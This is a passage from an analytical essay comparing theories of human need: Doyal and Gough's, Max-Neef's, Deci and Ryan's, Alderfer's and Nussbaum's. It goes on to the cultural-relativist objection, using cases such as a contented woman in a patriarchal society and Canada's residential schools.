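The argument so far identifies what people need but does not show that anyone owes it to them. Doyal and Gough try to derive this obligation from the duties that come with belonging to any social group. Assigning someone a duty presupposes that she can perform it. A group is therefore inconsistent if it holds her to a duty but denies her what she needs to perform it, so she is entitled to have those needs met. For instance, a city that fines a mother when her children miss school cannot consistently leave her with no way of getting them there.

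In a large group, most members never meet the strangers whose needs are unmet, and could do little on their own to help them. They must therefore support agencies that guarantee to meet those needs. Doyal and Gough think this is a plausible definition of a welfare state, in which people have rights to the means of welfare regardless of their property or income. The state must guarantee these rights but need not supply the goods and services itself. Because needs are universal, Doyal and Gough argue that the obligation to meet them extends to people in other countries.

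The argument is useful against people unmoved by appeals to compassion. Anyone who complains that the poor neglect their duties already accepts that they have duties, and so has to consider whether they have the means to perform them.

Consistency does not require as much as Doyal and Gough hope. A group can avoid the contradiction by dropping the duty instead of meeting the need. The city could excuse the mother from the school law, and her children would stay at home. Even if the group keeps the duty, the entitlement covers only what the duty requires. A plantation owner who forces an enslaved man to cut cane would defeat his own purpose by starving him, but the man can cut cane without knowing how to read. Doyal and Gough could reply that membership of a society involves broader duties, such as those of a good parent or citizen, which take education and independent judgment. But this reply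 helps only people whose society expects these things of them, and societies often expect little of the groups they treat worst.

The argument from duties also has trouble with people who bear none. It can cover a newborn baby, because she will have duties later and will be unable to perform them unless adults feed and teach her in the meantime. But it gives no entitlements to a child with a brain condition so severe that she will never understand a rule, because she will never have duties.

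Gough discusses the related problem that future generations cannot reciprocate what people do for them today. He replies that as many as four generations now live at the same time, and that people have obligations to their own children and grandchildren. He adds that those descendants will live worse lives if their neighbors, fellow citizens and strangers abroad suffer serious harm. These are good reasons to protect future people, but they do not come from any duties future people bear. The reasoning is also indirect, because it makes harm to a stranger matter through its effect on somebody's grandchild. By the same reasoning, a severely disabled child would have a claim only because her suffering makes life worse for her family and neighbors, whereas most people would say she has a claim of her own.

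Doyal and Gough can support her claim better with their starting belief that a society is less just the more its people suffer serious harm. This belief applies to people whether or not they can do anything in return. The argument from duties then serves to persuade people who doubt that their society owes its working members anything, but the case that it owes anything to its other members has to rest on harm.

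### People who cannot be autonomous

Doyal and Gough's appeal to harm raises another difficulty because they define serious harm as disablement in pursuing one's vision of the good. A severely disabled child may never form such a vision, and a man in the last stage of dementia may have forgotten his. Taken literally, the definition implies that a beating would not seriously harm someone who has no such vision to pursue, which hardly anyone would accept.

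Doyal and Gough can partly answer this objection because autonomy comes in degrees. Gough quotes a 2013 formulation in which the goal is to optimize "the potential of each individual" to keep taking part in activities that matter. A boy with a severe learning disability may be able to choose his clothes and greet his neighbors. On this reading, he needs whatever helps him do so, and a care home that chose his clothes for him and kept him in his room would be failing him. This covers most of the people the objection concerns, since few people have no potential to take part in anything.

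Doyal and Gough's theory does not cover the few people who have no capacity to act. In a footnote on a coma patient, Gough remarks that the man's fate will eventually depend on whether he regains this capacity. This suggests that if he could never act again, the theory would give doctors little reason to keep treating him. That conclusion may be acceptable for someone who feels nothing, but much less so for a child who can feel pain and comfort. A government could add a rule that protects everyone who can suffer. The rule would be compatible with Doyal and Gough's outlook, since they mention suffering alongside harm in their starting beliefs, but it does not follow from their definition of serious harm.

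### The contented participant in an oppressive role

Imagine a woman in a strictly patriarchal society who is healthy, respected and good at running her household. The law bars her from paid work and from voting. She has never wanted either, and she says she is happy. Has she suffered serious harm?

Doyal and Gough do not accept a person's happiness as proof that she has not been seriously harmed. Soper quotes their remark that if needs were only preferences, we would find nothing wrong with Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which drugs, sex and ignorance keep people content. In *Thinking about Human Need*, his reply to Soper, Doyal argues that anyone who condemns oppression must have a universal account of need. If people prefer pluralism to dictatorship because it helps human beings flourish, they have to be able to say what flourishing is.

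The woman is a harder case than Huxley's characters, because she is neither drugged nor ignorant. She may have all six marks of minimal autonomy and know her culture thoroughly, so only her opportunities are in doubt. She can act as a parent and a householder, but not as a worker or in some of the ways a citizen can. The law harms her, whether or not she minds, if everyone needs access to all four roles, but not if people participate fully by filling the roles their culture gives them. Doyal and Gough would probably call the law an arbitrary limitation, but her neighbors might regard it as reasonable.

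The answer is clearer for critical autonomy. If she is not free to work with others to change the rules, or to leave, she lacks something that Doyal and Gough count as a need. They treat critical autonomy as a capacity, so a woman who could vote, take a job or move away has what she needs even if she chooses to stay at home. A government that followed the theory would remove the legal barriers and teach girls how people live elsewhere, but it would have no reason to push her into a job.

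A critic could ask why she needs a capacity she does not want to use. If her vision of the good is to obey her husband, she can pursue it without political freedom. The most convincing reply is that her circumstances or beliefs may change. Her husband may become violent, or she may lose her faith, and by then it may be too late to get the education and rights that would help her leave. Like the woman who skips a vaccination, she needs protection against a danger she may never face. This reply works well for the freedom to leave but is less convincing for the ability to compare cultures, which a person may never need in order to escape danger.

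### Does the theory reach too far and list too little?

Gasper (1996), in *Needs and basic needs*, accused the theory of both "over-reach" and "parsimony," in a critique that Gough quotes at length. By over-reach, Gasper meant that Doyal and Gough try to justify too much by deriving needs from the avoidance of harm. He thought critical autonomy required different and stronger arguments. He also saw a moral problem, as well as a financial one, in promising optimal health care when medicine can keep elderly people alive at vast expense.

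Gasper concluded that the theory has a narrower version and a broader one. The narrower version concerns avoiding serious harm and suits a government that wants wide agreement on a decent minimum. The broader version includes critical autonomy and suits discussion of the good life. He warned that failing to separate them weakens both. In his later chapter, Gasper noted that the criteria for identifying needs range from surviving for a normal lifespan to human flourishing, and each produces a different set of needs.

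Gough accepts that the criticism is "well taken" and replies only briefly. He says it applies even more strongly to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities, though this doesn't defend his own theory. He also thinks the distinction between autonomy of agency and critical autonomy gives the two versions a firmer basis than Gasper allows. Drawing on Sen, he adds that people need political freedom to work out what their economic needs are, because this takes public discussion.

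Sen's point is a good reason for a society to allow free debate, but it does not show that each person without political freedom suffers serious harm, since someone can benefit from a debate she took no part in. So Gasper seems right that avoiding harm supports only part of critical autonomy, chiefly the freedom to escape a bad situation. A government using the theory would have to say which version it had adopted, because it might report that the woman in the patriarchal household had everything she needed under the narrower version but could not under the broader one.

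Gasper used "parsimony" to mean that the list omits everything that is not universally necessary for participation, including sex and religion. Soper had already called the list "somewhat puritanical and limited." Part of the answer is that Doyal and Gough were deliberately looking for the lowest common denominator of human action and participation, as Gough explains, rather than describing a good life. Gough leaves room for people to flourish beyond the list. A shorter list also has a political advantage. If religion were on it, a government might feel entitled to provide religion to citizens who want none.

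The complaint is more serious when a person loses something that is central to her own life but not a universal need. A devout Muslim whose government closes every mosque may no longer be able to pursue her vision of the good in the way that matters most to her. By Doyal and Gough's own definition, that could be serious harm, but none of the eleven intermediate needs clearly covers it, as appropriate health care covers insulin, which only some people need. The broader version of the theory would protect her through civil rights. Under the narrower version, all eleven needs could be met even though she had nowhere to worship with others.

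## Lists of needs without a ranking

The worshipper whose government has closed every mosque would have a clearer claim under some other theories of need. The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef counts identity as a universal need and names religion among the things that meet it. Nussbaum includes religious freedom in her list of capabilities that every government should secure. Unlike Maslow, neither ranks the items. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan also list needs without ranking them, but Clayton Alderfer, another psychologist, keeps a looser version of Maslow's order.

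### Max-Neef's nine needs

Max-Neef, the sociologist Antonio Elizalde and the philosopher Martin Hopenhayn wrote *Human Scale Development* (1989) for Latin American countries struggling with foreign debt and hyperinflation. They objected to judging development by gross national product, which measures the growth of objects, and proposed judging it by how well people can meet nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. They counted the lack of any of these as a form of poverty, so someone with a good income but no friends suffers from a poverty of affection.

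Max-Neef and his colleagues cross nine needs with four modes to make a matrix of 36 cells, which they fill with satisfiers. "Being" covers personal or collective qualities, "having" covers institutions, rules and tools, "doing" covers actions, and "interacting" covers places and times. For the need to understand, the four cells include curiosity, teachers, studying and schools. An education ministry that looked only at its schools and teachers could use the matrix to notice that its pupils had lost their curiosity.

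Max-Neef and colleagues treat food as a satisfier of the need for subsistence and education as a satisfier of the need for understanding. They distinguish satisfiers from economic goods, which are objects that make a satisfier work better, as books do for studying. They apply this distinction inconsistently, because food is an object but their matrix lists it as a satisfier.

The list rests on less evidence than Doyal and Gough's. Max-Neef and his colleagues appeal mainly to common sense, and they concede that nobody can be certain the needs are constant across history and cultures. They think identity and freedom probably became needs later in human evolution than the other seven, and that a tenth need, transcendence, may one day become universal. They call any such classification provisional.

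### Satisfiers that mislead and satisfiers that do more

Max-Neef and colleagues sort satisfiers into five kinds by their effects:

- Destroyers make it impossible to meet the need they are supposed to serve, and damage other needs too. Governments impose censorship in the name of protection, for example, at the cost of understanding, participation and freedom.
- Pseudo-satisfiers give a false sense of having met a need. Status symbols do this for identity.
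- Inhibiting satisfiers meet one need, usually to excess, in a way that obstructs others. An overprotective family keeps a child safe but leaves her little freedom.
- Singular satisfiers meet one need and do not affect the rest, as insurance does for protection.
- Synergic satisfiers meet one need and help with others. Breast-feeding nourishes a baby and also gives it protection, affection and identity.

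Maslow's frightened person in search of a Fuehrer fits the first kind, since authoritarianism is on the list of destroyers.

Formal democracy is one of the pseudo-satisfiers. A town might hold regular elections while its council always settles the budget with a few landowners beforehand. Residents who vote feel that they have taken part, but their votes don't affect the budget. That feeling can also make them less likely to go to a council meeting and object. The ballot, however, is listed among the singular satisfiers of participation. Voting may meet the need or only seem to, depending on what the council does with the votes, so an official could not classify it without knowing the town.

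Housing illustrates the advantage of a synergic satisfier. If a ministry hires a contractor to build houses for poor families, the families get shelter. If the families plan and build the houses together, they also learn skills and take part in decisions. An official who counted only finished houses would miss this benefit. But building takes up evenings and weekends when tired people might prefer to rest, and idleness is one of the nine needs. If the families built eighty houses for the price of the contractor's hundred, the ministry could not use the classification to decide whether their participation was worth leaving twenty other families without houses.

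### Why subsistence is an exception

Max-Neef and colleagues deny that any need is more important in itself than another, or that people must meet one before they can meet the next. They make an exception for subsistence, the need to stay alive. They argue that when someone can barely survive, a single intense drive blocks all the other needs. This is close to Maslow's account of the starving man. But once the man has enough to eat, Maslow expects safety to dominate, whereas Max-Neef and colleagues expect the remaining needs to operate together.

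In *Human Scale Development*, Max-Neef and his colleagues use the term "pre-systemic threshold" for the point below which one need takes priority over the others, but they never say where it lies. They are also inconsistent about which needs have one. They first call subsistence the only exception to their claim that needs have no ranking, but later write that a total lack of affection or the loss of identity can also drive people to self-destruction. If the later claim is right, any need could come first when the shortage is bad enough.

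They keep the exception narrow because they think a government that puts subsistence first will run assistance programs that supply one thing at a time and leave the poor dependent on outsiders. That may be a fair criticism of many programs, but it does not count against the ranking itself, since a government could put survival first and still help farmers grow their own food instead of sending them food parcels.

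### Filling in the matrix

Max-Neef and his co-authors expect communities to fill in the matrix themselves. In a typical workshop, fifty people work in groups of ten to list what prevents their society from meeting each need. Volunteers combine the results that evening. The next day nine new groups, one for each need, pick out the worst obstacles, and everyone then cuts the list further. At least a month later, the participants fill in a second matrix describing their utopia and discuss how to get from one to the other.

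In early 1987, fifty senior university officials and academics did the first exercise in Bogotá. Their final list of what was destroying Colombian society had twelve items, including aggressiveness, apathy, obedience and censorship. *Human Scale Development* concludes that Colombia's underlying problem was fear, and that a policy aimed only at violence might therefore address the wrong problem. But fear is not among the twelve items, and fifty academics and administrators could not speak for the country. The participants claimed only that the method had revealed unexpected sides of the problem, whether or not it had uncovered new truths.

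The method has lasted as a way of starting a discussion. According to *Understanding Max-Neef's model of human needs as a practical toolkit* (2023), people in many fields still use it to diagnose existing systems and sketch alternatives.

### Three psychological needs

Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory has a much shorter list because it covers only psychological needs. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) credit Deci and Ryan with formally identifying three needs in 2000: autonomy, competence and relatedness. *Satisfied and Secured* describes autonomy as feeling that one acts willingly. Competence requires opportunities to extend and show one's skills, and relatedness means feeling connected with others, caring for them and being cared for in return.

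*Basic Psychological Needs Theory* examines nine criteria that characterize the three needs. One is that satisfying a need must improve people's well-being and going without it must damage it. Deci and Ryan therefore do not count something as a need merely because people want or enjoy it. The needs must also be innate and universal, although people may meet them differently in different cultures and at different ages.

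Some researchers have proposed beneficence, the sense of doing good for others, as a fourth need, but it has so far passed only half of this test. *Using self-determination theory in research and evaluation in primary care* mentions early evidence linking it to greater well-being and more meaningful work. It did not qualify as a need because researchers had yet to show that people suffer when they have no chance to help others. Volunteering at a hospital may make a retired man much happier, but it doesn't follow that he would be harmed if the hospital turned him away.

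This test makes the list easier to challenge than Max-Neef's, because a critic can point to a missing piece of evidence. It is also less strict than the test Doyal and Gough used to rule out sex as a need. Psychologists usually look for associations across many people, and an association can hold even if a few people do well without the thing in question. Such evidence is a good reason for a government to protect friendship in general, but it cannot show that a particular recluse needs friends. Psychologists have also compared countries to test whether the needs are universal.

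### Acting willingly and being able to choose

Autonomy in self-determination theory is an experience, while in Doyal and Gough's theory it is an ability. If the contented woman in the patriarchal society runs her household willingly, she has autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, but without political freedom she lacks Doyal and Gough's critical autonomy.

Conversely, a person can have both of Doyal and Gough's kinds of autonomy and still not act willingly. A lawyer may reason well, know her rights and be free to leave her job or her country, yet go to work every morning only because she dreads her father's disapproval.

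Deci and Ryan can partly answer the worry that their standard is too lenient toward oppression. They distinguish doing something because one values it from doing it to avoid guilt or shame, even when nobody else is pressuring them. If the woman obeys her husband because she would despise herself otherwise, her need for autonomy is not fully met. But if she sincerely values obedience, her obedience counts as autonomous under the theory, even though she may value it only because she has adapted to her circumstances. A government that cares about oppression would therefore have to check people's legal rights as well as ask how they feel.

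### Alderfer's three groups

In 1969 Alderfer condensed Maslow's five sets of needs into existence, relatedness and growth (ERG). Existence covers Maslow's physiological and safety needs. Relatedness covers love and the respect of others, and growth covers self-respect and self-actualization. More than one group can motivate a person at once, so an underpaid nurse may want a higher wage, friendlier colleagues and more demanding work.

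Maslow had already allowed for some overlap, so Alderfer's larger change is his account of frustration. He agreed that people put more effort into higher needs once they have met the lower ones, but added that people who cannot meet a higher need put more effort into a lower one again. If the nurse's hospital never lets her take on harder cases, she may give up on growth and put her energy into friendships at work. Maslow had claimed that a satisfied need does not motivate anyone, but in Alderfer's theory the nurse may want more company even though she already has plenty.

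If Alderfer was right, employers and governments should be wary of taking demands at face value. Workers who ask for more money may be short of money, or they may have despaired of getting more interesting work. A pay rise would help in the first case but might soon disappoint everyone in the second. His theory gives officials a reason to investigate, but like Maslow's, it covers only what people pursue, not what anyone owes them.

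### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum writes about what people are able to do and be. She wants governments to secure these abilities and leave adults free not to use them. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she lists ten capabilities that she thinks every country's constitution should guarantee up to a basic level. The table pairs them with their nearest counterparts in Doyal and Gough's theory, largely following Gough's comparison.

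| Nussbaum's capability | What it includes | Nearest counterpart in Doyal and Gough |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Living to a normal age | Survival |
| Bodily health | Good health, food and shelter | Physical health, food and water, housing |
| Bodily integrity | Free movement, safety from assault, sexual satisfaction, reproductive choice | Physical security, safe birth control and childbearing |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, free expression, religious exercise, pleasure | Education, critical autonomy |
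| Emotions | Love, grief, freedom from overwhelming fear | Primary relationships, a secure childhood |
| Practical reason | Forming a view of the good and planning one's life | Critical autonomy |
| Affiliation | Living with and caring about others, self-respect, freedom from discrimination | Social participation, in part |
| Other species | Living with concern for animals, plants and nature | None |
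| Play | Laughter and recreation | None |
| Control over one's environment | Political participation, property, equal access to work | Political participation, economic security |

Nussbaum began her list from Aristotle's discussion of the areas of life in which almost everyone has to make choices, then revised it after talking with scholars from other cultures and with women's groups, notably in India. She hopes that people with different religions and philosophies can all endorse it. Gough replies that she has not systematically tested the list against the values of poor people, and that wider consultation might make it grow without limit. These objections have some force, but Gough is defending a rival theory, and he admits that he has not yet worked out how it can reconcile expert knowledge with ordinary experience.

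Nussbaum insists that a government cannot make up for a shortfall in one capability by supplying more of another. A country with excellent universities still fails a woman whose husband can beat her without being punished. Doyal and Gough agree, except for a few physical substitutions, such as eating more to make up for living in a colder place. Max-Neef and his co-authors regard trade-offs as a normal part of meeting needs. But they are describing how people live, and Nussbaum can accept that a mother gives up sleep to earn money while still holding the government responsible for her lack of both.

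Nussbaum's rule against trading one capability for another is useful to an auditor because it prevents a high average from hiding a failure. Like Gough's similar claim about needs, it is less useful to a minister whose budget cannot cover everything. Nussbaum says that practical reason and affiliation have a special role because they shape how people exercise the other capabilities, and Gough notes that she later seems to give bodily integrity a special status too. She does not derive a rule for spending money from these distinctions.

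### Why the lists disagree

Some of the disagreement is only about labels. Gough describes the headings on his own list as "verbal wrappings" around groups of characteristics. Doyal and Gough list health care and safe surroundings, at work and elsewhere. Gough marks these as missing from Nussbaum's list, but she includes good health, which people can hardly maintain without them. Max-Neef's matrix includes relationships with nature among the satisfiers of affection, while Nussbaum gives other species their own entry.

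Even a difference in how lists label needs can affect what people get. A factory inspector could cite Doyal and Gough's entry on safe workplaces, but with Nussbaum's list she would first have to show that the factory was damaging someone's health. David Clark surveyed poor people in a South African township and a village about what makes life go well. Gough reports Clark's conclusion that Nussbaum's list overlooks harsh realities such as bad working conditions and insecure incomes. The sample was small, covering only two communities, but it consisted of the kind of people such a list is meant to help.

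Other differences come from what each list is for. Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory leaves out food because it is about psychological well-being, so a government that copied its three needs into a welfare law would be misusing the theory. Alderfer wanted to explain motivation, Max-Neef wanted communities to examine their own situation, and Nussbaum wanted principles for constitutions.

Nussbaum's inclusion of play and other species is harder to explain by a difference in purpose or headings. She and Doyal and Gough all want standards that governments everywhere should meet, and no heading on Doyal and Gough's list clearly covers an adult's need for fun. A prison might feed its inmates well, keep them safe, treat their illnesses, offer classes and allow family visits, but forbid every game and joke. If the inmates stayed healthy and capable of making choices, they would have little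 to complain about under Doyal and Gough's list. Nussbaum would say that the prison denies them part of a fully human life. Max-Neef would probably agree with her, since he includes games among the satisfiers of idleness. They disagree with Doyal and Gough about what a good life contains and how much of it a government owes people, so more data on health would not settle the matter.

Nussbaum acknowledges that people have not reached a consensus about other species. Gough finds it incredible that the capability to live in relation to them should rank equally with bodily integrity. His objection is reasonable if the list states what justice requires everywhere, because a government could then fail a city dweller with no interest in animals by giving her no contact with them.

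The agreement between the lists is some evidence that they reflect more than their authors' tastes. Doyal and Gough developed their theory without knowing Nussbaum's work, and she did not know theirs when she developed hers. All the theories include close relationships, under names such as affection, relatedness and affiliation. The agreement is not proof, because academics with similar educations could share the same blind spots, but a government that left relationships out of its list would need a good reason.

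### What a government could take from these theories

All four theories supply a list, and Nussbaum's is the most detailed as a statement of what governments must secure. The theories provide much less detail about thresholds. Nussbaum promises a basic minimum for each capability, but Gough complains that she delivers little. Her entry on education does mention literacy and basic mathematics and science, which a ministry could turn into a standard, but "being able to laugh" provides no comparable basis for one.

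None of the theories has a complete rule for deciding which needs come first. A relief agency could use Max-Neef's exception for subsistence to decide to save lives first, but not to decide what to do next.

Self-determination theory is the most useful for measurement. Because its needs are experiences, researchers can ask people in a survey how far they feel willing, capable and connected. *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* argues that governments should include psychological needs in their national accounts of well-being. The results could show that people in one region were lonelier than those in another, though the government would still have to decide what level of loneliness is too high. Max-Neef's workshops produce richer answers that are harder to compare, since each community fills in the matrix in its own words.

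Max-Neef goes furthest in saying who should decide. He and his co-authors want local people to choose their own satisfiers, the means of meeting their needs, and representative teams to do the same for regions. But participants receive a matrix that already lists the nine needs, so they have much less say over what the needs are.

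## The objection that cultures make needs

A cultural relativist would ask why the communities in Max-Neef's workshops should accept his list of needs. Relativists about need hold that people's culture determines what they need, so no standard of need applies across cultures. If they are right, nobody can use lists like his to judge how another society treats its members, and a government should hesitate before applying one to its own minorities.

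### Three claims about culture

Relativists often run together three claims: that satisfiers vary between cultures, that needs themselves vary, and that no standard can judge between cultures.

Everyone in this debate accepts that satisfiers vary. Clark (2005), in *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, discusses Sen's example of bread, which people can eat or offer to guests. The nourishment a person gets from bread depends on age, metabolism and whether they have parasites, while its usefulness for entertaining depends on social conventions, their position in the family and whether there is a festival. A nutritionist could estimate how much bread a stranger needs to stay healthy, but would have to learn the local customs to know how much he needs to be a decent host. Doyal and Gough allow for this variation by looking for characteristics that different satisfiers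 share.

The claim that needs themselves vary goes further. A woman in a modern city who cannot read will struggle to find work, while a forager in a society without writing is not disadvantaged by being unable to read. A relativist would say that the city has made literacy a need. Nussbaum calls literacy "a concrete specification for the modern world" of a more general capability, and Doyal and Gough could similarly treat it as a local way of meeting the universal need to understand one's culture. Both descriptions fit the facts, but a universalist can redescribe any local need this way if the universal need is vague enough. For example, if a society shunned men who did not carry swords, a universalist could call a sword a satisfier of the need to participate.

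The claim that no standard can judge between cultures has the largest political consequences, and it does not follow from the other two. A doctor prescribes different diets for a diabetic and an athlete but judges both diets by their effects on health. Needs could likewise vary between cultures while a single standard, such as avoiding serious harm, explained why each was a need. To rule this out, a relativist has to argue that harm also means something different in each culture.

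### The case for relativism

The relativist can make a good argument from Doyal and Gough's own premises. On their definition, serious harm depends on a person's vision of the good, and people get much of that vision from their culture, so culture seems to help determine what harms them. A woman who wants above all to be a dutiful daughter may suffer more from a break with her parents than from having no say in her career, while a woman raised to value independence may suffer more from having no say.

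Doyal and Gough would reply that both women need health and the ability to act, whatever they hope to achieve. That is true, but it covers only what the two women's visions have in common. The dutiful daughter might regard her health as a small part of what she needs, and a government that protected it but broke up her family would do her little good.

Relativists can also argue from history. For about a century, the Canadian government and churches placed Indigenous children in residential schools, where staff often punished them for speaking their own languages. Officials claimed that the children needed a European education. Relativists can point out that those officials thought they knew what any child needed, had the power to act on that belief, and did not see themselves as imposing local values.

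### Soper's dilemma

Soper's dilemma is that a theory of need is either too vague to guide policy or detailed enough to look parochial. Her review in the New Left Review uses the example of Aristotle, who wrote that the conditions without which life or the good is impossible are "necessary." Hardly any relativist would disagree. But if Aristotle had listed those conditions, his universal theory would have looked specific to Athens. Soper suggests he might have named good meat, wine, leisure and democratic institutions for male citizens, and something quite different for women and slaves.

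Soper adds that relativists can accept that everyone has to avoid serious physical or mental harm. They object when a theorist tries to say exactly what that requires, or which satisfiers would guarantee it everywhere.

Nussbaum's list has the same problem. Few people would object to her first entry, being able to live a life of normal length. But her entry on control over one's environment, which Gough prints in full, includes the right to own land and movable goods on an equal basis with others, and freedom from "unwarranted search and seizure." That phrase closely resembles the wording of the Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution. A community of herders who hold their pastures in common might wonder why everyone needs the opportunity to own land. Nussbaum can reply that each society may specify the entries to fit local beliefs and circumstances, but the more freedom a society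 has to do this, the less the list can be used to criticize it.

The amount of detail matters less than Soper's dilemma suggests, however, because some kinds of detail are much more controversial than others. "Pregnant women need iodine" is more specific than "people need freedom," but it is far less likely to express a local value. Researchers can check what happens to children whose mothers lacked iodine, and the answer does not depend on how the mothers wanted to live. Detail about what causes an agreed harm is much less risky than detail about which ways of living are good, so a theorist can be quite specific about nutrition, and about much of health, without running into the dilemma. The dilemma is more serious for autonomy, because people disagree about how much autonomy they should have.

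### Are autonomy and self-actualization Western ideals?

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede argued that Maslow mistook American values for human nature. In *Motivation, leadership, and organization* (1980), he asked whether American theories of motivation apply abroad, and argued that self-actualization belongs at the top of the hierarchy only for people who prize individual achievement. Where people care more about security or belonging, one of those might belong at the top instead. He discussed the related idea of quality of life in *The cultural relativity of the quality of life concept* (1984).

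According to Inglehart and Oyserman (2004), many social scientists argue that Protestantism and civic emancipation gave Western societies institutions that championed individual choice, personal freedom and self-actualization. If so, a theorist from such a society might easily take these ideals for needs that everyone has.

Critics from outside that tradition have made similar charges. The Siksika Elders' view that a child is self-actualized at birth counts against Maslow's version. Nussbaum claimed to systematize thoughts that women pursue all over the world. But Gough cites the Argentine legal scholar Roberto Gargarella's objection that the United States does not represent the whole West, and that India, where Nussbaum did her research, does not represent everyone else.

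The origin of an idea does not determine whether it is true. European scientists discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and it infects people everywhere. But no experiment has confirmed a need for self-actualization as experiments confirmed the germ theory, so the idea's origin is at least a reason to look for evidence from other cultures. Maslow would probably have agreed, since he admitted he did not know whether even the desire for freedom was universal.

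The contrast between an individualist West and a collectivist East is also too simple. On newer country scores for individualism, East Asian societies fall near the middle of the scale or closer to its individualist end, and the most collectivist societies are in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. These scores change which countries a critic could cite in support of Hofstede's charge, but they do not refute it.

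The objection is strongest against self-actualization, which Maslow put at the top of his ranking on little evidence. It is weak against autonomy of agency. A woman who runs a household of fifteen relatives has to form aims, work out how to achieve them and notice when a plan is failing, even if all her aims concern her family. Gough says that he and Doyal designed the part of their theory covering health and autonomy of agency to fit all human societies, but he makes no such claim for critical autonomy. Someone who believes that God laid down the rules of her culture may see no value in questioning them.

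A theory can also focus on individuals without admiring independence. A relief agency that checks only whether each household has enough food will record a household as fed even if the men eat first and the daughters go hungry. The agency has to count individuals to find the hungry girls, whether or not it thinks they should grow up to be independent. Nussbaum defends her focus on the individual by arguing that each person has only one life. She says that among the major world religions, only Buddhism seriously challenges this focus.

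### Do relativists contradict themselves?

Doyal and Gough argue that every contemporary form of relativism is inconsistent. They find versions of it in orthodox economics, liberalism, Marxism, phenomenological sociology, theories of radical democracy and critiques of cultural imperialism. In each case, Gough writes, relativists reject universal standards "with one hand only to employ them" with the other. A critic of cultural imperialism, for instance, says that no culture may judge another, then condemns imperial powers for destroying the cultures of their colonies. If the powerful culture approved of conquest, the critic needs a standard from outside that culture to call it wrong.

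The objection to relativism works well against anyone who uses relativism to protect the weak. A person who thinks Canada wronged the children in its residential schools usually means that it really wronged them, not just that Indigenous people disapproved. Doyal and Gough's list of needs, which includes a secure childhood and significant primary relationships, helps explain why the children were wronged.

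A relativist can escape the contradiction by saying that she condemns conquest only by her own culture's standards. This position is consistent, but it would not let her tell a conqueror that he had made a mistake, only that her culture disapproved of what he did. Few critics of imperialism would be satisfied with that. Their dissatisfaction does not show that the position is false, however, so Doyal and Gough also need cases in which one standard plainly applies across cultures.

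### Tuberculosis and depression

Some relativists say that ideas of health belong to whole systems of thought, so nobody can rationally choose between one culture's idea of health and another's. Doyal and Gough answer with their simplest case, people from different cultures who have what Western medicine calls tuberculosis. Whether a patient blames bacteria or a curse, he will cough, lose weight and become too weak to work, and without treatment he may die. Antibiotics can cure the patient who believes in the curse, although his family may be unable to persuade him to take them unless a healer he trusts approves.

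The case is strong because the disease harms people by the standards of almost any culture. Farmers, monks and soldiers would all find it hard to do what their societies expect of them. Even a culture that welcomed wasting away as a sign of holiness would need members healthy enough to raise children and pass on their beliefs.

Depression is a harder case, because no blood test identifies it and people in different cultures explain it in incompatible ways. Gough relies on evidence that its symptoms disable people in similar ways across cultures. A relativist might suspect that researchers found the same symptoms everywhere because they looked for people who fitted their own definition. This is a fair worry about surveys that use a Western checklist, but it is less persuasive for severe cases, because the neighbors of someone who cannot get out of bed or feed her children will usually notice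 that something is wrong, whatever they call it.

The common symptoms of depression support a universal need for mental health, and so for part of autonomy of agency, but they cannot establish a need for critical autonomy, because people can lack it without showing any symptoms. The contented woman in the patriarchal household sleeps well, has plenty of energy and feels adequate to her tasks, so a psychiatrist from any culture would call her healthy.

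### Nussbaum on culture, diversity and paternalism

Gough summarizes Nussbaum's replies to three arguments against universal values. One argument, from culture, is that each society has its own norms, and that outsiders who apply foreign ones misunderstand it. Nussbaum replies that cultures are always changing, and that "people are resourceful borrowers of ideas." She thinks that setting "Western" against "non-Western" values oversimplifies tradition and hides the conflicts within each society. For example, an Indian woman who demands equal property rights is not speaking for the West, even if her brothers say she is.

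This reply makes it hard to say what a culture's own standard is. If a village council approves of marriage at fourteen and half the girls in the village oppose it, a relativist has to explain why the council's view counts as the culture's. She could say that each subgroup has its own standard, but the girls disagree among themselves too, and if she keeps dividing the group she will end up with one standard for each person. Her view would then be hard to distinguish from the view that people need whatever they prefer, and she would have to account for people who have adapted their preferences to deprivation.

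According to the argument from diversity, the world is richer for having many ways of life, and universal standards would make societies more alike. Nussbaum agrees that diversity is valuable where it does not harm people. Since some practices do harm people, she says, anyone who wants to preserve diversity needs universal values to decide which practices to keep. Her reply is convincing for a practice that leaves children malnourished. It is less convincing where the alleged harm is a loss of autonomy, because the two sides disagree about whether that is a harm. Nussbaum would preserve only practices compatible with human dignity, but a defender of arranged marriage may think that her family's customs respect dignity.

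The argument from paternalism is that a universal list prescribes what is good for people and ignores their own choices. Nussbaum replies that many traditional systems are themselves paternalistic, and that anyone who objects on behalf of people's choices already accepts one universal value, the opportunity to think and choose for oneself. This reply works against a critic who wants individuals to decide. It works less well against a council of elders who want the community to decide for its members, since they never claimed that individuals should choose. But because the elders accept paternalism by the community, they can object only to who practices it, not to paternalism itself.

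Nussbaum also argues that people who gain new capabilities do not want to lose them. For example, she says that women who have had a choice about wearing the veil and return to it rarely insist that the law should force every woman to wear it. If she is right, this is evidence that these women value the option even when they do not use it. But people adapt to freedom as well as to deprivation, so their later preference for having a choice does not by itself show that they needed one before.

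### Neglect and interference

Soper accepts that many people who warn against cultural imperialism mean well. But she argues that if every attempt to speak about other people's needs is domination, people who do not care about "the deprivation of others" can use relativism as a respectable excuse. A donor government, for example, could cut its aid to a famine region and describe the cut as respect for local ways of life. Soper therefore considers Doyal and Gough's project more politically progressive than the relativists' respect for difference, whatever her objections to the details.

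Her warning is about the effects of believing relativism, but a theory can have bad effects and still be true. Belief in universal needs has been misused too, as the residential schools show. A standard that a government cannot avoid by appealing to culture helps prevent neglect. Letting the people affected challenge the standard, and the way officials apply it, helps prevent interference. The risk of interference is therefore a reason to limit the power of officials, but not to deny that starving people everywhere need food.

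### A questionnaire in 32 countries

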